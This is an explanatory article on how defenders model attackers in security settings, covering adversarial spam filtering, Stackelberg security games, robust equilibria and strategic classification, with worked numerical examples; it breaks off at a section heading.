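# Simulated attackers as stand-ins for real ones: what happens when the defender's assumptions about the attacker are wrong

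## Simulated attackers and what the defender assumes about them

A simulated attacker is a model of an adversary that a defender builds to design, train or test a defence. It can be a few lines of algebra describing what a spammer gains from a delivered message and loses by rewording one, or a program that breaks into a copy of a company network thousands of times while another program learns to stop it. The real attacker is whoever or whatever the defence faces in use, and may have different incentives and beliefs and try different moves. The defender's assumptions about the attacker's possible actions, gains, losses, beliefs and way of choosing make up the attacker model, and any difference between that model and the real attacker is a model mismatch. A mismatch can barely affect the defence or make it useless.

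Defenders simulate attackers because real attacks are rare and hard to detect, which makes them poor training material. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) point out that a network often has no attacker in it, and they cite surveys that put the rate of false alerts at 20% to 32%. A log of past alerts is therefore an unreliable record of past attacks.

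Reproducing attacks on a live system is dangerous too. Many automated network defenders learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and their errors could disrupt a network that people depend on. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason simulators are the standard place to train them. An emulated network, which runs real software, is safer than a live one but slow. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built one from 37 virtual machines, and their automated attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals unopposed. They trained their defenders in a simulator and used the emulated network for testing.

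Defences trained in simulation depend on the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on learning defence policies for working networks, describes the gap between simulator and operational network as the recurring obstacle to deployment. Hicks and colleagues warn that defences will be brittle if the simulated attackers they are trained against use simplistic, predictable or overt strategies. This warning is the judgement of 25 practitioners at a workshop, not a measurement, though it fits much of what follows.

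The last reason to simulate attackers is that real ones change their behaviour once a defence is in place, so even good records of past attacks cover only attacks on the old defence.

### The first model of adversarial classification

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, formulated this last problem mathematically, using spam as their test case. Existing methods handled data that drift over time, but did not let the drift depend on the classifier itself, as it does when spammers study a filter. Their model has three steps.

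The defender first trains a naive Bayes classifier to filter spam, which requires labelled mail that no attacker has tampered with but no knowledge of the attacker. The classifier measures how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, treats the words as independent, and adds the logarithms of those ratios to get the log odds that a message is spam. It blocks the message when the odds pass a threshold set by the values assigned to right and wrong decisions. In one experiment, a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The threshold was therefore (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocked a message only if it was more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate mail.

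The attacker then works out the optimal change to each message. A message's gap is the distance between its log odds and the (log) threshold. Each permitted edit has a cost and lowers the log odds by some amount, and the attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that closes the gap. If that set costs less than the gain from delivery, the attacker makes the edits; otherwise, the attacker sends the message unchanged. Suppose the gap is 3, and each innocent-looking word costs 1 to add and lowers the log odds by 0.5. Adding six words closes the gap at a cost of 6. A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message will add them, but one who gains 5 will not. To work this out, the attacker must have complete knowledge of the filter's features, probabilities and threshold. The attacker also assumes that the defender has not considered attackers at all.

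The defender then computes the best reply. For each received message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it. It includes the received message itself only if the attacker would have sent it unedited. This total replaces the old estimate of the message's probability among spam, while the estimate for legitimate mail stays the same. To do this, the defender must know which edits are possible, how much the attacker loses by making each one, and how much the attacker gains from delivery. The defender must also be right in assuming that the attacker solves the problem exactly and targets the old filter.

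Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Delivery was worth 20 to the attacker. Adding or replacing a word cost 1, or, in one variant, each added character cost 0.1. With the penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the number of spam messages that got through was:

| What the spammer does | Original filter | Adversary-aware filter |
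|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The recovery is impressive, but the attacker in the test was the same simulated attacker that the defender had planned for. That attacker would never send a spam message undisguised if the original filter would catch it and disguising it was profitable. The new filter therefore gives the undisguised message zero probability as spam and lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues noticed a benefit of this, which is that fewer legitimate messages get blocked. But in the added-words test, all 387 spam messages that the original filter caught could have been disguised at a profit. A spammer who sent them unchanged should get every one past the adversary-aware filter, so the defence would fail against an attacker less capable than the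 one it was built for.

### Best responses and common knowledge

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. The attacker's edits are a best response to the original filter, and the new filter is a best response to those edits. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that each player adapts only once, so the attacker never responds to the final filter.

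A Stackelberg game solves that problem. The defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) describe how the defender chooses. For each defence d, the defender finds the attack a*(d) that maximises the attacker's expected payoff, then picks the d that maximises the defender's own expected payoff when the attack is a*(d). If several attacks suit the attacker equally well, the defender needs a rule for ties. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) uses the cautious rule of assuming the attacker will choose the one that hurts the defender most.

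In a Stackelberg game, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs and probabilities, because the attacker's best response, a*(d), depends on them. The attacker can see the defence and does not need to know why the defender chose it.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Arguments that two players will reason their way to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by switching alone, usually assume common knowledge. This is because when both sides move at once, each has to forecast the other's choice, which depends on the other's forecast. In economists' version for players with private information, the players may not know each other's payoffs, but they must still share a common prior, the same starting probabilities over what those payoffs might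 be.

The security literature uses the term "common knowledge" loosely. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) says that the 2004 spam model makes very strong common knowledge assumptions, meaning that each side knows all of the other's parameters. In the strict sense, the model rules out common knowledge, because the spammer believes that the defender is naive and the defender knows that this belief is false. Dalvi and colleagues avoided equilibrium because the number of possible classifiers and edits makes it intractable to compute, and because they thought it highly unrealistic to expect an opponent to play optimally. They conceded that neither side would know the other's parameters in practice, but supposed that a rough guess would generally be possible. Whether a rough guess is good enough is an open question for any defender who assumes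 values for the attacker's parameters, with or without common knowledge in the strict sense.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The defender needs to forecast the action probability, which is the probability that the attacker takes a given action. The attacker's decision depends partly on its belief about detection, meaning its own estimate of the chance of getting caught. A defender who uses the true detection rate in place of that estimate can get the forecast badly wrong.

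In the game in Dritsoula and colleagues' paper, an attack brings the attacker a reward whether or not the defender detects it, and detection brings a penalty. Suppose the reward is 10 and the penalty is 40. An intruder who puts the chance of detection at q expects 10 − 40q, so the attack looks worthwhile if q is under 25%. Suppose also that the sensors actually catch half of all such intrusions. A defender who assumes the intruder knows this will give an attack a probability of zero. But an intruder who puts the chance of detection at 10% expects to gain 6 and attacks.

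Galinkin and colleagues assume that real attackers normally do not know the detection rate or the false alarm rate, and have to weigh the risk of being caught without them. In adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method, the defender is also uncertain about the attacker, and derives the probabilities of the attacker's actions from distributions over the attacker's costs and beliefs.

### Five kinds of mismatch

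An attacker model can go wrong in at least five places.

1. Wrong costs or gains: the defender assumes that a spammer will pay for at most 20 extra words, and the spammer's software adds 200 for nothing.
2. Wrong beliefs: the defender assumes that an intruder knows how often the sensors fire, and the intruder thinks that nobody is watching.
3. Wrong choice rule: the defender assumes that a spammer computes the cheapest disguise, and the spammer reuses last month's template.
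4. Missing actions: the attacker model allows only added words, and the spammer breaks up the telltale words with punctuation.
5. Adaptation after deployment: the spammer opens an account behind the new filter and sends test messages until one arrives.

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) uses a shorter list, standard in machine-learning security, of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. These correspond to beliefs, actions and gains. The paper does not list the choice rule separately because its formula for an attack already assumes that the attacker picks the optimum. That assumption is wrong for the lazy spammer above.

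A defender can correct a wrong cost estimate with better data, or hedge by planning for a range of costs, but no adjustment of the numbers helps with an attack that is missing from the list of possible actions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises this problem with a training environment for network defence, where predefined adversary models limit which attacks the defender encounters. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, has the same limit because someone must decide beforehand which alterations to allow.

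Adaptation differs from the other four because the defence itself causes it. An attacker model that is accurate at deployment can be wrong a month later. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this on a small scale. In each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the filter's latest decisions and attacked that model, and then the defender responded. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. This happened because innocent words that the spammer overused came to look like signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a round of disuse they looked innocent again. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. But the spammer still followed a fixed procedure, and always modelled the filter as naive Bayes no matter how the filter had changed.

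### How to measure the damage

There are two sensible measures. V(d, a) is the defender's expected payoff from defence d against attacker a. The modelled attacker is m, the real one is r, and d(m) and d(r) are the best defences against each.

- Shortfall = V(d(m), m) − V(d(m), r): what the model promised, minus what the defender got.
- Regret = V(d(r), r) − V(d(m), r): what a correctly informed defender would have got, minus what the defender got.

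A spam experiment in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* shows how much accuracy classifiers can lose when the defender assumes there is no attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on 4,601 emails, then let an attacker change at most two words in each spam message. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, went from the most accurate of the four to the least, falling from 94.6% to 66.3%. Since 39.4% of the messages were spam, a filter that let everything through would have scored 60.6%. Naive Bayes was the least accurate on clean mail, at 89.1%, but still scored 77.4% under attack.

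In the mailing-list experiment, the original filter was expected to miss 94 spam messages but missed 481 when the attacker added words, a shortfall of 387. The informed filter missed 93 under the same attack, so the regret was 388.

If the real attacker is weaker than the modelled one, the defender may do better than promised, making the shortfall negative, and still do worse than an informed defender would have. For example, the defender may shut down machines unnecessarily to stop an all-knowing intruder who does not exist. A defender who tracks only the shortfall will miss this loss, which is the "price of pessimism" in the title of Galinkin and colleagues' paper.

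Regret can also be very small. Choi and colleagues measure almost exactly this quantity, which they call headroom, as the improvement from defending against the true attacker instead of a default guess. On a data set about the energy use of buildings, headroom was 0.14 in R² (the share of variation that a model explains) when the defender was unsure what the attacker knew. When the defender was unsure what the attacker could do, headroom was generally below 0.02, so perfect information about that attacker's capabilities would hardly have helped.

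Measuring regret requires knowing the real attacker, which is possible in an experiment, where the researcher plays the attacker, but rarely in the field. Measuring shortfall requires only running the defence against the real attacker. Much published work measures neither. Nyberg and colleagues observe that most network-defence agents have been tested only in simulation, often on the same problem they were trained on. A test on the training problem measures only the promise, V(d(m), m).

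## Theory: guarding against an attacker whose preferences are misjudged

Regret was close to zero on Choi and colleagues' energy data, and 388 spam messages out of 481 in the mailing-list experiment. Security games help explain why a wrong assumption can do so little harm in one setting and so much in another. A security game is a Stackelberg game in which the defender has too few guards to cover every target. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns those probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and picks a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs built on this model. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols for the police at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights.

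To choose the probabilities, the defender has to estimate what each target is worth to the attacker. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Designing the Game to Play* that work on these games usually takes those values as given. A small error in them can more than triple the defender's loss.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a single guard stands at target A with probability c, and otherwise at target B. The defender loses 10 from an unguarded hit on A and 2 from one on B. The defender believes the attacker gains 6 from an unguarded hit on A and 4 from one on B. Neither side gains or loses anything when the attacker hits a guarded target.

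The attacker expects 6(1 − c) from A. B is unguarded whenever the guard is at A, so the attacker expects 4c from B. Both equal 2.4 at c = 0.6. If c is lower, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 10(1 − c), which is more than 4. If c is higher, the attacker hits B and the defender loses 2c, which is more than 1.2. The defender therefore wants the lowest c that still sends the attacker to B, which is 0.6, with a predicted loss of 1.2.

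The promised loss of 1.2 depends on the attacker choosing B when indifferent between the targets. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, the defender loses 4.0 half the time and 1.2 the other half, or 2.6 on average. If A is really worth 6.6 to the attacker, 10% more than the defender assumed, attacking A brings 2.64 and attacking B brings 2.4, so the attacker hits A every time and the defender loses 4.0. A defender who knew the true value would have set c at about 0.62 and lost about 1.25, so the regret from the error is about 2.75.

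An error of the same size in the other direction does little harm. If A is worth only 5.4 to the attacker, the attacker strictly prefers B and the defender loses 1.2, as predicted. A defender who knew the attacker's true preferences would have lost 1.15.

The attacker's expected gains change smoothly as the value of A rises, but the choice of target does not. The attacker goes from never hitting A to always hitting it as soon as A pulls ahead. The defender can buy some margin by guarding A more heavily:

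| c (probability of guarding A) | Loss if the attacker hits B | Loss if the attacker hits A | Value of A above which the attacker switches to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 3.50 | 7.43 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 3.00 | 9.33 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 20.00 |

At c = 0.7, the defender loses an extra 0.2, and the attacker switches only if A is worth over 50% more than the defender estimated.

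### Why the best plan ends in a tie

The optimum in this example falls exactly on the point where the attacker switches targets, which is normal in security games. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) explain why in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*. If one target were strictly the most attractive, the defender could protect it better by moving guards from targets that have more than they need. This stays worthwhile until another target becomes equally attractive.

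Shi and colleagues give a formula for the result when any guard can protect any single target. Let R be the attacker's payoff at a target when it is unguarded and P the payoff when guarded. Every target in the tie gives the attacker the same expected payoff, M, and the defender guards each of them with probability (R − M)/(R − P). M is the value that makes these probabilities add up to the number of guards. In the example, (6 − M)/6 + (4 − M)/4 = 1, so M = 2.4 and c = 0.6.

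The probabilities come entirely from the attacker's payoffs, which the defender has to guess. Every tied target enters into M, so an error about one of them changes how heavily all the others are guarded. The defender's own losses, 10 and 2, only determine which of the tied targets the defender hopes the attacker will hit.

### Relying on the attacker to break ties favourably

The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker picks whichever target is best for the defender. The usual justification for this seemingly generous assumption, which *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) states for the case of a single defender, is that a slight adjustment makes the attacker strictly prefer that target. For example, setting c at 0.601 breaks the tie and raises the loss to only 1.202. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) also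 accepts the assumption when there is one follower, on the grounds that an indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what is best for the leader.

That defence works for ties but not for errors. At c = 0.601, the attacker switches to A once it is worth about 6.03.

Sometimes the slight adjustment does not exist. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show this with four targets and one patrol, which covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The payoffs are:

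| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 2, where catching the attacker is worth 100. If the patrol splits its time equally, targets 1, 2 and 3 all give the attacker an expected payoff of zero, and target 4 is worse. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender gets 50. But the attacker strictly prefers target 3 if the patrol spends slightly less time on the group of three, and target 1 if it spends slightly more. No schedule makes target 2 the unique best choice, and near the equal split the defender is guaranteed only about zero. Guo and colleagues' alternative puts the patrol on the group with probability 9/14. A small adjustment from there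 makes the attacker choose target 4, which gives the defender about 8.8. Here the defender knows every payoff exactly and is wrong only about how the attacker breaks ties.

The difficulty disappears if patrols can skip any target on their route and the target that the defender wants attacked already has some protection. The defender can then remove a little of that protection. Air marshals cannot do this because they have to fly whole tours.

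Guo and colleagues also generated random games with 400 to 800 targets, in ten settings with 50 games each. Depending on the setting, the standard solution's predicted payoff was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games. A different strategy would have secured more in 4% to 14% of games, so the standard strategy was often still the best available even when its predicted payoff was too high. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5. With so few possible values, the games contain exact coincidences, like the one at target 2, that would almost never occur with finely measured payoffs.

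With several defenders, it is unclear what it means for the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour. *Multidefender Security Games* gives an example in which two defenders each expect the attacker to hit the other. Assuming the worst is not much better. Mutzari and colleagues point out that each defender then plans for an attack on a different target, although the attacker will hit only one.

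### The maximin guarantee

A defender who does not trust estimates of the attacker's payoffs can play the maximin strategy, which gives the best guaranteed result whichever of the listed actions the attacker takes. In the two-target game, this strategy equalises the defender's losses across the targets. Setting 10(1 − c) = 2c gives c = 5/6 and a loss of 1.67 whichever target the attacker hits. The calculation does not use the attacker's payoffs, so errors in them do not affect the guarantee.

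In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the defender gets this protection automatically. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the Stackelberg, Nash and maximin solutions coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games. If the defender in the example had assumed that A was worth 10 to the attacker and B was worth 2, the attacker's point of indifference would have been 5/6. If the true values are 6 and 4, the attacker hits B and the defender loses 1.67, as expected. An informed defender would have lost 1.2, so there is some regret, but the loss cannot be greater than expected. Misjudged preferences can make the loss greater than expected only if the defender was counting on the attacker to want something other than the defender's maximum harm.

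Maximin strategies can waste guards on targets the attacker would never choose. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard. If the attacker hits target 1, the defender loses 1 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker hits target 2, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. The maximin strategy is to guard target 2, which caps the loss at 2. But the attacker always hits target 1, because it gains at least 2 there, even when the target is guarded, and at most 1 from target 2. The maximin defender therefore loses 1, while a defender who trusted the estimates of the attacker's payoffs would have guarded target 1 and lost nothing.

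The guarantee also covers only the attacks the defender has considered. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game can hit both A and B at once, and the defender has not anticipated this. At c = 5/6, the expected loss is 1.67 at each target, or 3.33 in total, which is twice the guaranteed maximum. A defender who had considered a double attack would have kept the guard at A permanently and lost 2. Assuming that the attacker is strictly opposed to the defender does not help here, because the maximin calculation left this attack out.

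### When it does not matter whether the attacker is watching

The Stackelberg model also assumes the attacker knows the guarding probabilities. If the attacker cannot watch the guards and has to guess the probabilities, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when a defender who is wrong about whether the attacker can watch would have done better with a different strategy.

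Every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits one target and guards may cover any subset of the targets on their routes. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker with a higher expected payoff than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The defender could then start from a strategy that achieves that minimum and remove a little protection from the targets that tied as the attacker's best options under the original strategy. Those targets would still tie as the best options, but each would have more protection than it had originally. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy could not have been optimal.

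Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that Nash equilibria in these games are interchangeable. Any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, so the defender cannot pick the wrong one. According to the paper, the conditions for both results hold at Los Angeles airport, where each checkpoint or dog team covers one place.

In the two-target game, c = 0.6 is the right choice whether or not the attacker is watching, but the defender's loss differs. If the attacker isn't watching, the attacker hits A one time in six in the Nash equilibrium, and the defender loses 1.67 on average instead of 1.2. No other value of c would do better against that attacker, so wrongly assuming that the attacker is watching causes a shortfall of 0.47 but no regret.

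A Stackelberg strategy can fail to be a Nash strategy when patrol routes are rigid. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack and rigid routes, this failure occurred in fewer than 6% of games, and the figure fell to zero as they added more routes. Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once.

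One of their examples shows why. A defender has one guard, and the attacker hits two of three targets. A hit on target 1 causes a loss of 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. A hit on either of the others causes a loss of 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender benefits from guarding target 1 two-thirds of the time, because this diverts both attacks to the other targets and keeps the expected loss to 5. If the attacker is not watching, the attacker hits target 1 anyway, and a guard there reduces the loss by only 1. The same strategy then loses about 12.8 on average, but even the best strategy against this attacker, which never guards target 1, loses 12.5. The wrong assumption therefore causes a large shortfall but very little regret, since most of the extra loss comes from facing an attacker whom guards cannot deter.

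All of this concerns what the attacker observes. The proofs assume the attacker's payoffs are known, so they don't cover the jump from 1.2 to 4.0.

### Planning for near-best responses

A defender can use its estimates of the attacker's payoffs without trusting them completely. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker may take any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best available. The defender plans for whichever of those actions would harm it most. A robust Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender's best strategy under this assumption and the attacker's most harmful response to it from among those actions.

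With δ = 1 in the two-target game, the defender needs B to beat A by at least 1. This means 4c − 6(1 − c) ≥ 1, so c = 0.7 and the loss is 1.4. Each further unit of δ adds 0.1 to c and 0.2 to the loss, until δ reaches 2.33 and the defender is playing the maximin strategy. Neither c nor the loss jumps, and the loss returns to 1.2 as δ shrinks to zero.

The defender does not need to know why the attacker falls short of the best response. The attacker may have misread the guarding probabilities or made a mistake, or the defender's estimates may be wrong. If every estimated payoff is within e of the truth, the attacker's true best option can look at most 2e worse than the best option in the defender's model, because the model may undervalue the first by up to e and overvalue the second by up to e. A δ slightly above 2e therefore covers every such error.

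Gan and colleagues prove that the defender's payoff in a robust equilibrium always lies between the maximin payoff and the strong Stackelberg payoff. A tighter bound depends on what they call the inducibility gap, Δ. For each attacker action, there is a largest margin by which the defender can make the attacker prefer it to every other action, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the robust strategy gives up at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg payoff, as long as δ is smaller than Δ.

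The proof mixes the strong Stackelberg strategy, with weight 1 − δ/Δ, and the strategy that most strongly favours the desired action, with weight δ/Δ. The first leaves that action at least tied, and the second adds a margin of δ. In the two-target game, guarding only A makes B better by 4, and guarding only B makes A better by 6, so Δ is 4. With δ = 1, the mixture is three parts c = 0.6 to one part c = 1, which gives c = 0.7, as before. The bound is very loose here. Converted to the example's units, it allows a loss of up to 3.7, but the actual loss is 1.4.

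If Δ is zero, there is no such bound. This happens in Guo and colleagues' four-target game, where no schedule makes target 2 strictly the best. For any δ above zero, the robust payoff in that game is at most about 8.8, far below the predicted 50. The defender's payoff can also stop varying smoothly with δ once δ reaches Δ.

Neither of the simpler strategies is a reliable substitute. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the strong Stackelberg strategy and the maximin strategy both earn at least 0.25 less than the robust strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Robust strategies are hard to compute, though this is not an obstacle when there are only a handful of targets. The exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of attacker actions, and even a close approximation is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

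Mutzari and colleagues take another approach, designed for several defenders, which replaces the attacker's all-or-nothing choice with probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs and concentrate on the best targets. A small error in the payoffs then changes the defender's expected loss only slightly. This is reasonable if attackers make mistakes, or as a way of averaging over the defender's own uncertainty. But the smoothness is only an assumption about the attacker, so if the real attacker calculates exactly, the loss at c = 0.6 still jumps to 4.0 as soon as A is worth more than 6.

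### How close real games are to a switch

An optimal plan tends to put the attacker at or near a switching point by design, but this is harmful only if the defender would lose much more at one of the tied targets than at the other and the estimates are wrong in the direction that leads the attacker to choose that target. In the two-target game at c = 0.6, the defender loses 4.0 if the attacker chooses A and 1.2 if the attacker chooses B. If the losses were 1.3 and 1.2, the same error would hardly matter.

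None of these papers measures how often real games meet both conditions. The rates that Korzhyk and colleagues and Guo and colleagues report come from payoffs drawn at random, unlike the values of real targets. Gan and colleagues do not say how a defender should choose δ, which requires some idea of how wrong the estimates are. The proofs also do not establish how real attackers choose, and people in experiments depart from best response in ways that would make the switch less abrupt. Simulated network games provide some measurements of the losses that ties cause.

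A defender can at least test a particular plan by changing an estimated payoff and working out the attacker's choice again. In the two-target game, raising the value of A by 10% increases the loss from 1.2 to 4.0. At c = 0.7, the same change leaves the loss at 1.4. The defender can repeat the test for each estimated payoff.

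## Theory: classifiers built on the wrong manipulation costs

The attacker in a security game makes a single choice, so a small error in the defender's assumptions about payoffs can redirect the whole attack. Spam filters and credit scores apply to many people, who each decide separately whether to game the rule. A wrong assumption about their manipulation costs changes the outcome for only some of them, so the damage depends on how many are affected.

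Strategic classification studies this problem. A defender announces a rule that accepts or rejects people based on features such as their income or the number of credit cards they hold. Each person can alter those features at a cost, and does so if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. Altering the features does not make anyone more qualified, so the defender designs the rule for the altered features. This is a Stackelberg game in which the people being classified play the attacker's part, although many of them are qualified. Anyone may alter their features, unlike in the 2004 spam model, where only spammers edited their messages.

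The usual formulation of strategic classification comes from Hardt and colleagues (2016). It assumes that everyone has the same cost function and that the defender knows it, as Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) note in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*.

### A threshold set for the wrong reach

Suppose that people who score 5 or more are qualified, and the defender assumes that everyone can raise their score by at most 2, an amount we call their reach. The defender therefore sets the threshold at 7. If the assumption is right, the classifier accepts everyone whose original score is at least 5 and nobody else.

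If the true reach is 1, only people who start at 6 or above can get to 7, and the rule turns away qualified people between 5 and 6. If the true reach is 3, unqualified people between 4 and 5 get in. The share of wrong decisions depends on how the original scores are spread:

| Original scores | True reach 1 | True reach 2 | True reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
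| Uniform from 4 to 6 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second population, the rule rejects everyone if the reach is 1 and accepts everyone if it is 3, so it does no better than a coin toss. The defender makes the same mistake in both rows, but the results differ because the populations have different numbers of people whose original scores lie within one point of the qualifying mark. A defender who knew the true reach would have set the threshold at 6 or 8 and made no errors, so the whole loss is regret.

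The defender can estimate this exposure without knowing the true reach by sampling scores from before anyone had a reason to alter them and counting how many fall close to the cutoff on either side.

### When some features are cheaper to change than others

Most classifiers combine several features. A linear classifier multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and accepts anyone whose total passes a threshold. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes the cost of changing features with a cost matrix. In the simplest case, the matrix holds one number per feature, and a larger number means a higher cost.

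They prove that the most anyone can gain in total score is u × ‖β‖\*. Here u is the longest move that acceptance is worth, measured in cost-weighted distance, and ‖β‖\* is the dual norm of the weights β, which measures how sensitive the score is to cheap changes. With two features, weights β₁ and β₂, costs s₁ and s₂, and ordinary straight-line distance, the reach is

u × √(β₁²/s₁ + β₂²/s₂).

The costs are in the denominators, so an error in a small cost changes the estimated reach far more than an equal error in a large one. With u = 1, both weights equal to 1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.04, the reach is √26, or about 5.10. If the defender assumes s₂ = 0.05, the estimated reach is 4.58. The same error of 0.01 in s₁ changes the estimate by only 0.001.

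### The worst-case theorem

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's first result, Theorem 3.1, concerns any two cost functions with different cost matrices, c₁ and c₂, and any number ε from 0 to ½. They prove that there is some population for which both of the following hold:

- Under each cost function, some classifier makes no errors.
- Every classifier that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂, and every classifier that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁.

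The last clause of the published theorem has a misprint. It gives the error rate of 1 − ε "under c₂", but the classifier is perfect under those costs. In their proof, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld derive the failure under c₁.

The proof places the qualified and unqualified people on either side of a boundary, with a gap between them smaller than the difference in reach between the two cost functions. In a one-feature version, every unqualified person starts at 4.9 and every qualified person at 5.1. If the defender assumes a reach of 2, any threshold above 6.9 and up to 7.1 appears to separate the two groups perfectly. If the true reach is 1.7, the qualified people can get only to 6.8, so they all fail. If it is 2.3, the unqualified people can get to 7.2, so they all pass. With 10% of the population qualified, the error rate is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

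This is a worst-case result, because the proof starts with an error in the cost estimate and then chooses a population to suit that error. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee, for every population, of the form "if the cost estimate is within 1%, the classifier will be accurate". It does not imply that a 1% error makes a classifier inaccurate on a given data set. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a classifier that misjudges the reach by 0.3 misclassifies 3% of cases.

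### The result for Gaussian data

Theorem 3.2 is not a worst-case result over populations. It gives the exact loss for one ordinary kind of data, in which the two groups are equally common and each forms a round, bell-shaped cloud. Let m be half the distance between the centres of the clouds and e the amount by which the defender misjudges the reach along the line joining them, both in units of the clouds' standard deviation. The excess risk, which is the regret measured in error rate, is

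Φ(m) − ½[Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best weights in this model are the same whatever the costs, so a wrong cost estimate only shifts the threshold. One group then suffers more errors and the other fewer.

With m = 2, an informed defender has an error rate of 2.3%. The formula gives the following totals for a misinformed one:

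| Misjudged reach (standard deviations) | Excess risk (percentage points) | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 46.6 | 48.9% |

Small errors in estimating the attacker's reach do almost no harm here, because the two groups are about equally common near the best boundary, so a slight shift adds about as many mistakes in one group as it removes in the other. The harm becomes severe once the error is about half the distance between the groups' centres, which puts the boundary through the middle of one group.

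Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude, more pessimistically, that a slightly incorrect cost can be very harmful even on benign data. They plot the excess risk for up to 1,000 features, keeping the centres a fixed distance apart and shrinking the clouds as they add features. On some curves the excess risk climbs rapidly towards 50 percentage points, even though the defender has every cost right to one part in ten billion.

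An error that small can matter only if the reach is enormous. Underestimating every entry in the cost matrix by one part in ten billion overstates the reach by half that proportion. For this to move the boundary as far as the centre of one group, the reach has to be about ten billion times the distance between the centres. If the reach only equals that distance, the defender has to underestimate the costs by about 56% to move the boundary as far. The curves are correct, but they describe populations in which some features take almost no effort to change and the classifier relies on them anyway. Defenders without such features have much less reason to worry about tiny errors.

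### Why overestimating the attacker does not solve it

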